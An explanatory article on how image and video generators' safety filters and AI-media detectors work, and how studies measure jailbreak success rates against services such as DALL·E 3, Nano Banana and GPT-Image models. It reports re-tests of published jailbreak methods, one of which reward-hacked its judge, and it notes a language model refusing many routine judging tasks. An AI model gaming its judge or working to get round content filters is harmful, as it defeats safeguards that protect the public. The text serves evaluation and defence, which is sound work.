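# How safety filters and AI-media detectors in image and video generation are bypassed and defended

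## Where filters and detectors sit in an image or video generator

An image or video generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a clip. The popular ones run as online services, and OpenAI's users alone make 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Two kinds of classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into classes) are used around these generators. A safety filter blocks requests and outputs that it judges to break the operator's content rules, such as rules on violence or extremism. People disagree about what those rules should prohibit. A detector judges whether media was made by AI or captured by a camera. Both kinds of classifier make mistakes, some by accident and some because a person has worked to cause them.

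### One request, from prompt to published picture

Suppose a teacher asks for a photorealistic picture of a lighthouse in fog for the cover of a school newsletter. A prompt filter first checks the words. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden terms or as elaborate as a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with the operator's rules in its instructions. This request breaks no rule, so it goes on to the text encoder, a neural network that converts the words into numbers, and the generator produces a picture to fit those numbers. A second safety filter, called an output check, inspects the picture before the teacher gets it.

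The operator may also mark the file with a watermark, signed metadata, or both. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a hidden signal in the picture that a matching detector can read later. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin, attached to the file. C2PA is an industry standard for this metadata.

The teacher puts the newsletter on the web, and a stranger wants to know whether the lighthouse picture is a real photograph. If the marks have survived, the stranger can check them with a matching reader. If they have not, or if the generator's operator never added any, the stranger has to rely on a trace detector, a classifier that infers from the pixels alone whether a file is AI-made. The stranger has only the published file, which the website may well have shrunk and recompressed, and lacks the operator's access to the prompt, the original picture and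 the account's history.

Real products double up some of these stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language-model policy check that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. Behind that sits a monitor, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about intent and content policies, which examines all text and pictures on their way into the image model and then the finished image on its way out. OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together, since an edit can break the rules when neither half does so alone. The images carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID. (Images 2.6 followed within about two months, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it.)

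Google Cloud says a request to Gemini's image models can stop at three points: the model can decline in words, a filter can block the prompt, or a filter can block the response. Google checks both the prompt and the picture for hate, violence and sexual content. It checks only the prompt for personal information and vulgar language, and only the picture for faces that the customer's settings disallow.

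Video generators have the same layout, but there is more material to inspect. Google Cloud filters text, image and video prompts for its Veo model and withholds finished clips that fail its checks. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* listed output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions among the items its safety models checked. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a newer video model, mentions production filters and SynthID but does not explain how the filters work.

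Stacking two filters helps only to the extent that they miss different things. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test using prompts designed to draw out prohibited images. An automated judge found that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The prompt layer caught 77.2 percent of the 685, and the image layer caught 87.3 percent. If the two layers' misses were independent, about 20 images would have passed both. In fact 27 did, which slightly suggests shared blind spots, though the counts are too small to be reliable. The two layers together still did much better than either alone.

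### How the generator makes a picture

The usual engine is a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models could produce high-quality images, and their recipe is still the easiest one to follow. Training starts from a real picture, x₀, and adds random noise to it in many small steps. Because the noise follows a bell curve, one formula gives the result after any number of steps t:

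x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is pure noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Halfway through their schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise 0.96. After the last step, the picture is effectively gone, with a weight of about 0.006.

A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise that was added. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise, over many pictures and randomly chosen steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats this until it reaches step zero. Each step moves the picture a little closer to what the network has learned pictures tend to look like, rather than recovering an original hidden in the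 starting noise.

The process described so far does not use the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of generators. It adds an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and restore it, so that denoising can run on the compressed version with far less computation. It also adds cross-attention, a mechanism through which the denoising network takes in the text encoder's numbers. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that this happens at every step, so the prompt steers the picture throughout. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the autoencoder reduces each side 16-fold, which turns a square of 2,048 pixels a side into a grid of 128 by 128. Because denoising runs on this compressed version, an output check has no ordinary picture to inspect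 until the process is nearly over.

Newer systems put a language model in front of the generator or build the generator into one. Qwen-Image-2.0 replaces the plain text encoder with Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images. Qwen3-VL's internal numbers then guide a separate diffusion network. BAGEL, the model in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), runs interleaved text and compressed image data through a single network that began as a language model. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes a third group, including Chameleon and Emu3, that predicts an image piece by piece without diffusion, much as a chatbot predicts words.

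Commercial developers publish less about their designs, but they have moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a multimodal reasoning model that generates both text and images. In thinking mode, OpenAI's Images 2.0 can search the web and reason before it generates an image, and Mediasat reports that developers using Images 2.6 can set how much the model plans a scene beforehand.

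When a language model plans or rewrites the request, the generator may receive different text from what the user typed. A filter that checks only the user's words would then miss the text that the generator uses. OpenAI's monitor avoids this problem by covering all input to the image tool. The language model can also refuse the request.

### Scores and thresholds

Many filters and detectors reduce an item to a score. One way to get a score is through an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text or an image, from a network whose training gives items of similar meaning similar lists. Think of each embedding as an arrow. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

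cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the two lengths, so only direction counts. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0, which means they are unrelated. Real embeddings have many more entries, but the calculation is the same. The Qwen Team uses a similarity score of this type to clean its training data. It scores each picture against its caption with CLIP, a pair of encoders that gives images and texts embeddings in one common space, and discards image-caption pairs that score low. A safety filter can use the same measure to compare a request with the embeddings of prohibited subjects. Other filters use a network trained to output a score directly.

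Either way, the system blocks an item if its score is at or above a set threshold. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes this rule for confidence scores on its image model's responses. For generated images, customers can choose among three levels of strictness, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. The middle one is the default, and Google warns that the loosest may let through more objectionable content.

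A small invented example shows what the choice of threshold does. An output check has scored ten images, five of them prohibited and five harmless:

| Image | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | prohibited | 0.95 | blocks | blocks |
| B | prohibited | 0.85 | blocks | blocks |
| C | harmless | 0.75 | passes | blocks (false positive) |
| D | prohibited | 0.70 | passes (false negative) | blocks |
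| E | prohibited | 0.55 | passes (false negative) | blocks |
| F | harmless | 0.45 | passes | blocks (false positive) |
| G | harmless | 0.35 | passes | passes |
| H | prohibited | 0.30 | passes (false negative) | passes (false negative) |
| I | harmless | 0.20 | passes | passes |
| J | harmless | 0.10 | passes | passes |

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, and a false negative is a prohibited item that it misses. At a threshold of 0.80, the filter blocks nothing harmless but misses three prohibited images. At 0.40, it misses only one but blocks two harmless images. One of these, C, might be a kitchen scene with a lot of spilled tomato sauce. No threshold classifies all ten images correctly, because C scores higher than three of the prohibited images, so fixing the errors would require a better scoring method.

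Researchers use AUROC to compare scoring methods without picking a threshold. It is the probability that a random prohibited item outscores a random harmless one. Pairing each prohibited image with each harmless one makes 25 pairs. A and B outscore the harmless image in all five of their pairs, D and E in four each, and H in two. The total is 20 out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.80. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every harmless item outscores every prohibited one. The calculation is the same for a detector, but each pair consists of one AI-made and one genuine item.

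The name "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" comes from drawing the same count as a graph. The curve plots the share of prohibited images caught against the share of harmless images wrongly blocked as the threshold falls from its highest value. Each harmless image adds a strip one fifth wide under the curve. The strips have heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so their total area is again 0.80.

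AUROC doesn't take into account the threshold a filter actually uses, so a filter with a high AUROC can still miss many prohibited prompts. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, tested a range of prompt filters on thousands of harmless and prohibited prompts that people had labelled. OpenAI's moderation service ranked the prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but at its operating threshold it caught only 44 percent of the prohibited prompts and wrongly flagged 0.14 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model that the researchers used as a filter, caught 91 percent of the prohibited prompts but also blocked 55 percent of the harmless ones.

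Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse summary. In the same test, Llama-Guard-3, a language model built for moderation, caught none of the prohibited prompts but still scored 68 percent, because a filter that blocks nothing is right about every harmless prompt.

An operator still has a reason to keep its threshold high, because even a false-positive rate of 0.14 percent would mean 5.6 million wrong refusals in 4 billion harmless requests. Figures for missed items are therefore hard to judge without the matching false-positive figures, and OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 doesn't include the rate at which its filters block ordinary harmless requests.

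### Prohibited and AI-made are separate questions

Scores and thresholds work alike in safety filters and detectors, which makes the two easy to confuse. Four pictures keep them apart:

| | Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-made** | the teacher's lighthouse | a generated recruitment poster for a terrorist group |
| **From a camera** | a tourist's snapshot of a real lighthouse | a photograph of a real killing, posted by the killers as propaganda |

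Every cell contains an example, so knowing whether an image is AI-made does not determine whether it is prohibited, or vice versa. A website that removed everything its detector flagged would take down the teacher's lighthouse and leave the propaganda photograph up. A flawless safety filter would pass both lighthouses and would not help the stranger tell them apart. The output check inside the generator does not need to determine origin, because everything that reaches it is AI-made.

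### Natural and adversarial error

Filters and detectors make natural errors on unusual inputs that nobody meant to fool them with. For example, a filter may mistake tomato sauce for blood, or a detector may flag a genuine photograph that a phone's software has heavily processed. An error is adversarial when someone searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

The search against a safety filter aims to find a bypass, or jailbreak, which is an input that passes every safety filter and yields output that breaks the content rules. Jin and colleagues require that the prompt filter pass the altered prompt, that the output check pass the image, and that the test's judge (a person or model) find the image harmful. The image must also match the original prohibited request, which excludes harmful images unrelated to what the attacker wanted.

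An attacker can also search for an adversarial perturbation if the classifier takes images. This is a small change to the input, computed to make the classifier err. The change can be too faint for a person to notice because the classifier's score depends on many pixel values, and tiny shifts in each can add up to a large shift in the score.

How the attacker conducts the search depends on what they know about the classifier. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's internals and can calculate which changes would move the score. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and operators have some control over how much those outputs reveal. For example, Google Cloud can return scores for many categories but does not expose them for some of its more sensitive filters. Secrecy gives limited protection because an input made against one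 classifier sometimes also works on another that the attacker has never seen, which is known as transfer. An attacker can therefore develop an input on a public model and try it on a private one.

A filter's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it resists attack, because it describes performance on the inputs in a test, while an attacker needs only one input that works. If a filter misses 1 percent of prohibited prompts, someone who tries once has a 1 percent chance of getting through. If each rewording were an independent draw, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95 percent after 300. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that recognizes the meaning of a request will tend to block most rewordings of it, which lowers the attacker's odds, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise them. The 1 percent miss rate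 does not show which effect is stronger.

OpenAI's own tests fall somewhere between the natural case and the adversarial one. OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, and with the more detailed of the two Images 2.5 models, 1.09 percent of them ended with a prohibited image on the user's screen. But the set of prompts was fixed, so the tests don't measure what happens when a person changes a prompt after a refusal. OpenAI states that the findings apply to that set and to the safeguards as it configured them.

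Operators can at least limit the number of attempts. OpenAI monitors for patterns of biological misuse across conversations and suspends some of the accounts involved. This defence does not depend on any single filter decision being correct. A trace detector that anyone can download has no comparable protection, because an attacker can privately test as many altered files as they like and publish only one that passes.

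## What counts as a bypass, and what success rates measure

A bypass counts only if the resulting image breaks the content rules, so anyone counting bypasses must judge each image against those rules. This is fairly easy for some rules but hard for those on violence and extremism, because the same image can be acceptable in one setting and prohibited in another, and the people who label test images often disagree. Published success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker had and on who or what judged the images, so two honest tests of the same generator can produce very different rates.

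### Violence, extremism and context

Violent output, in the broadest sense, is an image or clip that depicts physical harm to people or animals, or its results. Extremist output is media that praises, promotes or recruits for a group or ideology that advocates violence for political, religious or racial ends. The first definition is mostly about what the media depicts, and the second is about its purpose. An operator has good reason to prohibit only some violent output, since a generator that refused all of it would be of little use to newspapers, historians or film studios.

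A picture in the style of a war photograph might show a wounded man on a stretcher in a shelled street. It depicts injury, so it is violent in the broad sense. A news site could use it to illustrate an essay on civilian casualties, and an armed group could use the same file to celebrate the shelling. The output check runs before anyone adds a caption, so it has to allow the picture for both uses or block it for both.

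A picture of a 1930s rally with a swastika on a banner can help explain the period in a history textbook. A picture of a heroic-looking young man in modern clothes standing in front of a swastika banner is probably propaganda. A filter that looks only for the symbol blocks both pictures, and one that ignores symbols allows both. A better filter would consider the rest of the scene and the wording of the request, but a stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can claim to be writing a textbook.

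A film poster of an actor aiming a pistol at the viewer shows a weapon and a threat but no injury. Posters like this hang at bus stops, but a rule that treats visible weapons as violence would prohibit them. If the poster also showed a body on the floor, people would probably disagree about whether to prohibit it.

Sometimes people can't even agree on what a picture depicts. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, measured how often automated attacks could get prohibited images out of commercial generators. They give the example of an image with a red liquid that resembles blood, next to objects that suggest something harmless. Whether it counts as violent, they write, depends on the policy and on the annotator's interpretation. (An annotator is a person who labels test items.)

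### A taxonomy built from seven policies

One way to reduce the arguments is to write blunt rules. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the usage policies of four image generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX) and three companies (Microsoft, Meta and Google) into a taxonomy of six categories and 14 subcategories. They used it to build a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts.

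| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Pornography | explicit; borderline |
| Violence | weapons and conflicts; bloody content |
| Disturbing content | terrifying content; other disturbing content |
| Illegal activities | theft and robbery; drug crimes; illegal trade; other |
| Copyright infringement | logos; cartoon characters |
| Political sensitivity | political figures; political metaphor |

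"Bloody content" means any image featuring blood, including medical images. The war photograph therefore counts as violent if it shows any blood on the stretcher, and a drawing of a blood donation for a hospital leaflet counts too. Annotators don't have to decide whether the red liquid is harmful, only whether it is blood. The film poster probably also counts as violent, because the definition of "weapons and conflicts" lists weapons among its examples of depicted violence. Most horror posters would fall under "terrifying content", which covers grotesque figures designed to provoke fear.

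A swastika in a textbook has no obvious place in the taxonomy, which has no category for hate or extremism. The nearest fit is "political metaphor", which covers images that express political views through symbols and so applies equally to a newspaper cartoon and a recruitment poster. "Political figures" covers any depiction of a leader or public official. The taxonomy therefore includes an ordinary portrait of a president but may not include a terrorist group's recruitment poster if it shows no weapons or blood.

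Developers group prohibited content into different categories. Google Cloud's filters, for example, have a hate category. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface for its GPT-Image models has two moderation levels, one much more permissive than the other. They chose female nudity for their main comparison partly because every service they tested prohibits it. They say the criteria for their other categories depend more on context and vary between systems.

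A benchmark built on a merged taxonomy measures how readily a generator makes the kinds of image the taxonomy lists. It doesn't show that those images break the operator's rules, which may be narrower than the taxonomy.

The choice of prompts also affects success rates. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 candidate prompts and kept 6,432. They removed near-duplicates, ran the rest through two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded any prompt whose pictures lacked the intended content. When they tested eight open generators on the remaining prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average rate of risky output, at 92.3 percent, and FLUX was third, at 88.9 percent. They conclude that more capable models tend to carry greater risks. That may well be true, but filtering the prompts with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX biased the comparison toward higher rates for those two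 models.

### How far people agree

A test of any judge needs human labels to compare it with, and the RISE study reports how consistent its labels were. Annotators sorted generated images into three classes: no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only "explicit" counted as a violation. The study summarises their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

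κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an image, averaged over all images. Three annotators make three pairs. All three pairs agree if the annotators all choose the same label, one pair agrees if only two annotators do, and none agree if all three labels differ. P_e is the share of pairs that would agree if the same labels were assigned at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

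Suppose 60 percent of all labels are "no or weak violation", 20 percent "borderline" and 20 percent "explicit". Two annotators who labeled at random in these proportions would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. If pairs of annotators actually agree 70 percent of the time, kappa is (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46.

Kharlapenko and colleagues report kappas for nudity from 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the generator. For the other categories, three annotators each labelled 433 images from DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model. Kappa was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate or dehumanizing content. With the invented mix of labels above, a kappa of 0.24 would mean two annotators agreed on the label for a hate image about 57 percent of the time.

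The annotators may have disagreed partly because they were given only the three class names, with no detailed rubric or examples. Kappa also depends on the mix of labels, so small gaps between categories mean little. The gap between nudity and hate is large enough to take seriously, and it would make sense if annotators can mostly see nudity in the picture but have to interpret the picture to recognize hate.

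A reported success rate for hate or violence is less reliable than one for nudity, even if the same people measured both with equal care. If two annotators often disagree about whether an image is a violation, an automated judge can match at most one of them.

### One generator, several success rates

An attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and researchers choose what goes on the bottom of it. Some divide by the number of images, and others by the number of prompts, where a prompt counts as a success if any of its images breaks the rules. The chance of at least one success follows the same formula as for repeated attempts on a filter, where p is the chance that one image breaks the rules and k is the number of independent tries:

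1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5 percent, the success rate is 5 percent with one image per prompt, 9.8 percent with two, and about 14 percent with three (1 − 0.95³). Zhang and colleagues make two images per prompt and Kharlapenko and colleagues make three, so the same generator, with a 5 percent rate per image, would have a success rate about 1.5 times as high in the second study.

Images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. DALL·E 3's nudity rate in the RISE study was 13.3 percent per prompt. The rate per image was between 4.4 percent, if each successful prompt produced only one prohibited image, and 13.3 percent, if each produced three.

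Zhang and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion 3 show how much the measured rate depends on the method. To compare their benchmark with older ones, they generated one image per prompt and used two existing classifiers as judges. On prompts for pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities, the model produced risky images 78.5 percent of the time. In their main test, they generated two images per prompt and used their own judge, and the unweighted average across the ten subcategories in those four categories was about 91 percent.

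A success rate can also leave out some attempts. Kharlapenko and colleagues first used 2,500 images on DALL·E 3 to find approaches that worked, and people confirmed success for 5.2 percent of the prompts in that phase. They then used 1,500 more images on the best approaches, and the 13.3 percent comes from this second phase alone. Pooling the two phases would give roughly 8 percent. The pooled figure is more relevant to an operator that watches accounts for suspicious patterns, since it can examine all 4,000 requests. The 13.3 percent figure is a better guide to how often an attacker succeeds when reusing an approach that has already worked.

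Finally, a success rate describes the particular system tested. With no filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images for an average of 79.0 percent of the T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added four safety filters to the same model, the figure fell to 8.9 percent. The test favored the filters, since one of them was a word list that the researchers had compiled from the benchmark's own prompts. Still, rates for a bare model and for a complete service measure different things, and a headline that names only the model doesn't show which was tested.

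### Who judges the output

Automated attacks generate thousands of images, too many for people to inspect individually, so researchers generally rely on an automated judge. Precision and recall measure the judge's errors. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags.

The judge's precision matters most for the RISE study's headline figure. The judge flagged at least one image as graphic violence for 38.1 percent of prompts on GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model. On a human-labelled sample, its precision for graphic violence was 0.50, meaning half of what it flagged was actually graphic violence. Multiplying the two gives 19.1 percent, which the study calls the precision-adjusted rate.

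The correction is rough. The labelled sample had only 79 images, of which 20 were real violations and about 40 were flagged by the judge. With so few images, the true precision could plausibly be between 0.35 and 0.65, which would put the adjusted rate between about 13 and 25 percent. The correction also applies a per-image precision to a per-prompt rate. A prompt with two flagged images counts as a violation if either flag is correct, so the adjusted rate may be too low. Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for violations the judge missed.

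Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images and used them to compare judges. Their own judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images, with written criteria for each category. During pilot runs they revised the criteria after inspecting false positives, then froze them before the reported comparisons. The other judges, all used in earlier attack studies, were NudeNet (an open-source nudity detector), CLIP-NSFW (a classifier built on CLIP) and InternVL2 (an open language model that accepts images). The table gives precision and recall for nudity, in percent.

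| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 / 70 | 56 / 91 | 68 / 71 |
| NudeNet | 67 / 8 | 17 / 5 | 71 / 24 |
| InternVL2 | 35 / 79 | 29 / 95 | 33 / 95 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25 / 11 | 28 / 77 | 63 / 57 |

NudeNet misses most violations, which makes a generator look safer than it is, while InternVL2 flags far too many images, which makes it look less safe. The study's text gives NudeNet's recall as 4 to 8 percent on well-defended systems. That range fits DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, but the study's own results also include 12 percent on another Google model and 24 percent on GPT-Image-2. The samples are small, and the GPT-Image-2 figure represents only five of 21 confirmed violations. Even at the higher figures, NudeNet is a poor judge of these systems.

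A judge, like a filter, has a threshold, and the measured violation rate can depend heavily on where it is set. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and the study counts 0.7 or more as a violation. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 images, raising the threshold to 0.8 increased Gemini's precision from 59 to 100 percent but cut its recall from 77 to 9 percent. With that threshold, the study would have reported far fewer violations for DALL·E 3.

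Some language models are unusable as judges because their safety training makes them refuse to assess many images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242 of 582 images. Six other models that answered reliably agreed with Gemini on 75 to 84 percent of the images, so the study's criteria are not specific to one model, but the judges are not interchangeable.

Zhang and colleagues found that off-the-shelf classifiers recognised some kinds of risky image but missed others. Q16 recognised 88.5 percent of bloody images but only 10.5 percent of explicit pornography, while CLIP-NSFW recognised 97.8 percent of the pornography but 2.2 percent of the bloody images. For their benchmark, they instead told a small language model which risky element to look for in each picture, which raised its average from 71.0 to 91.8 percent. These figures are the shares of risky images that each judge recognised, so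 they don't measure false alarms. Telling a judge which violation to look for might make it report violations that aren't there.

### Re-testing earlier attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues used their calibrated judge to re-test attack methods that others had published. Two of these, RPG-RT and FGPI, had reported success rates of 31.3 percent and 85.7 percent on DALL·E 3. The re-tests found much lower rates.

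In the study's own run of RPG-RT against DALL·E 3, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, or 52 percent, while the calibrated judge accepted three of the 990 images, or 0.3 percent. The study presents these figures side by side, but the first is a share of prompts and the second a share of images. If the three accepted images came from three separate prompts, the judge's rate per prompt would be 3 of 33, or about 9 percent. The fall from 52 percent to at most 9 percent is still large, but much smaller than a fall from 52 percent to 0.3 percent.

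NudeNet was much less precise here than on the labelled DALL·E 3 images, where its precision was 67 percent, because RPG-RT had used NudeNet's score as its training signal. RPG-RT had learned to produce whatever NudeNet flags, including harmless images that NudeNet gets wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. A judge's precision on one collection of images does not predict its precision on images that a program has optimized against it.

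The re-test of FGPI used an open generator with OpenAI's moderation around it. Of 75 prompts, the local judge counted 55 as successes and the calibrated judge counted five. When the researchers made the moderation much stricter, FGPI had no successes. FGPI's developers had released neither code nor training data, so the researchers had to imitate the method from its published description, which means their results can't refute the 85.7 percent figure.

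In re-tests on open generators, three more methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, reached success rates of 92 to 100 percent, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero under both their own judges and human review, so bad judging can't explain the failures. More likely, the commercial service has defences that the open models lack, and OpenAI has since closed the gaps that older attacks used. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that developers often patch their systems against prompts that used to work.

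White Circle attributes the high success rates in recent work mainly to poor judges, reward hacking and successes that depended on particular starting prompts. The RPG-RT result supports this well. Overall, though, the re-tests are stronger evidence about DALL·E 3 at the time of testing than about whether earlier researchers were wrong when they published. White Circle also describes the re-tests as "best effort". Several methods depended on private data or curated prompts, and the researchers sometimes had to replace a component because the original language model now refuses the task.

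### Rates on commercial systems

White Circle's own attack succeeded more often than the older attacks against the same services. The table shows its success rates as percentages of prompts, with three images per prompt. People confirmed the nudity violations. The other rates are adjusted for the judge's precision unless marked otherwise, and the judge's raw rates are in brackets.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
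|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (human-verified) | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 (10.1) | 20.9 (54.9) | 19.1 (38.1) |
| Hate or dehumanizing content | 32.9 (69.9) | 21.3 (33.6) | 31.0 (51.7) |
| Self-injury | 0.9, human-verified (1.8) | 47.0 (50.5) | 11.2 (14.3) |
| Suicide | 10.1 (21.4) | 9.0 (15.0) | 7.4 (12.3) |

No system is safest in every category. GPT-Image-2 has the lowest rate for nudity and nearly the highest for hate. On the two newer systems, the rates for violence and hate are two to nine times the rate for nudity. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the open model PixArt-α, which produced risky images for 20.8 percent of the explicit pornography prompts and 92.8 percent of the weapons prompts. They suspect that developers put most of their effort into blocking pornography. If so, the usual practice of testing on nudity, though reasonable for measurement,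 will tend to make generators look safer than they are on violence and extremism.

Comparisons between rows need some caution. The hate figures are the least reliable in the table because annotators agreed least about that category, and for the two newer systems the precision comes from one person's labels on 30 high-scoring images per system. The violence rate for Nano Banana 2 depends on a judge that was right about only 38 percent of the images it flagged. The self-injury rate for the same system may be too low, since the judge missed 42 percent of the violations in the labelled sample. The length of the runs also varied, as did the language model that wrote the prompts for two of the DALL·E 3 rows.

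The nudity row is more reliable, but it has no margins of error. A budget of 1,500 images allows for about 500 prompts, so chance alone would give GPT-Image-2's 3.3 percent a range of roughly 2 to 5 percent, and similarities among the prompts would widen it further. GPT-Image-2's ranking below the other two is reliable, but the gap between Nano Banana 2 and DALL·E 3 is less certain.

The annotators were members of the author team, so they were labelling the output of their own attack. White Circle sells AI security and has a commercial interest in showing that generators are vulnerable. However, human review substantially lowered every nudity rate (from 24.4 to 13.3 percent for DALL·E 3, for example), which would be unexpected if the annotators were eager to count successes. Having an outside team label the images would settle the question of bias better than guessing at motives.

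### Newer models, higher rates

By October 2026, both companies had released newer image models, and White Circle tested those too. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports a success rate of 20.7 percent for Google's Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5 percent for its predecessor. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two models in Images 2.5, the rate was 7.8 percent, up from 3.3 percent. A success again meant that at least one of three images broke the nudity rules.

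Both rates more than doubled, which would be a large change if the tests were otherwise alike. EURweb's account, which relies on a report by Startup Fortune, mentions criteria that White Circle had calibrated against human reviewers, but it is unclear whether people confirmed each violation, as they did for the older models. If the new figures came straight from the automated judge, part of the rise would be false positives. The judge's unreviewed rates for the older models were 5.1 percent for GPT-Image-2 and 15.8 percent for Nano Banana 2, so the increases to 7.8 and 20.7 percent for the newer models would be much smaller.

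White Circle offers two possible explanations, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have prioritized new abilities over securing them. Watson notes that neither explanation is proven, and that OpenAI and Google did not at first respond to Ars Technica's questions about the results. The first explanation fits the trend Zhang and colleagues report in open models, though their selection of prompts weakens that evidence.

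OpenAI says the safety system of Images 2.5 keeps the foundations of the Images 2.0 system and adds safeguards. The attack rate could still be higher, because the newer model may give attackers more to exploit and some of the added safeguards may address risks other than nudity. OpenAI's own figure for one of the Images 2.5 models, about 1 percent on a fixed set of difficult prompts, does not contradict White Circle's 7.8 percent. White Circle's software could adapt its prompts to earlier results, had three tries with each prompt, and tested only one category. White Circle's October figures do not cover OpenAI's later Images 2.6.

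### A second report with other numbers

In January 2026, a group of mostly Chinese university researchers published a broader comparison with far worse results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It reports safe rates, where higher is better, so subtracting a safe rate from 100% gives the figure to compare with an attack success rate (ASR).

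| Test | Nano Banana Pro: safe | Unsafe | Seedream 4.5: safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark prompts | 60.0 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 52.1 |
| Established attacks | 54.0 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Regulatory compliance | 65.6 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

The drop from a 46 percent unsafe rate for Nano Banana Pro in the January tests to 9.5 percent for nudity on Nano Banana 2 in the RISE study doesn't show that Google fixed most of the problem between the two models. The January tests covered a mix of risks, and rates can vary widely by category on one system. In the RISE study, Nano Banana 2's rates ranged from 9.0 to 47.0 percent. The choice of judge could matter just as much. Only 19 percent of the Nano Banana Pro images that InternVL2 flagged as nudity in that study were real violations.

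The benchmark row gives the share of unsafe results on standard prompts, without any attack. For Nano Banana Pro that share is 40 percent, and attacks raise it by only six points, to 46 percent. For Seedream 4.5, attacks add 28 points. A reader who saw only the rates under attack would miss that Nano Banana Pro has a problem with ordinary risky requests, while Seedream 4.5 has a problem with deliberate evasion as well.

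Ma and colleagues also report that Nano Banana Pro often turns an unsafe request into a harmless picture, while Seedream 4.5 either refuses outright or lets the content through. A test that treated every delivered picture as a failed defence would count these harmless pictures against Nano Banana Pro. Requiring the judge to find a violation in the image itself avoids this error.

Kharlapenko says that tests of image generators lack agreed minimum standards for measuring such weaknesses, Infobae reports. White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent testing, arguing that the laboratories now evaluate themselves and set their own standards. White Circle sells AI security and could gain from such a requirement. Outside testers would still need an agreed way to count bypasses before their results could be compared with each other or with the developers' results.

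## Prompt filters and why rewording can defeat them
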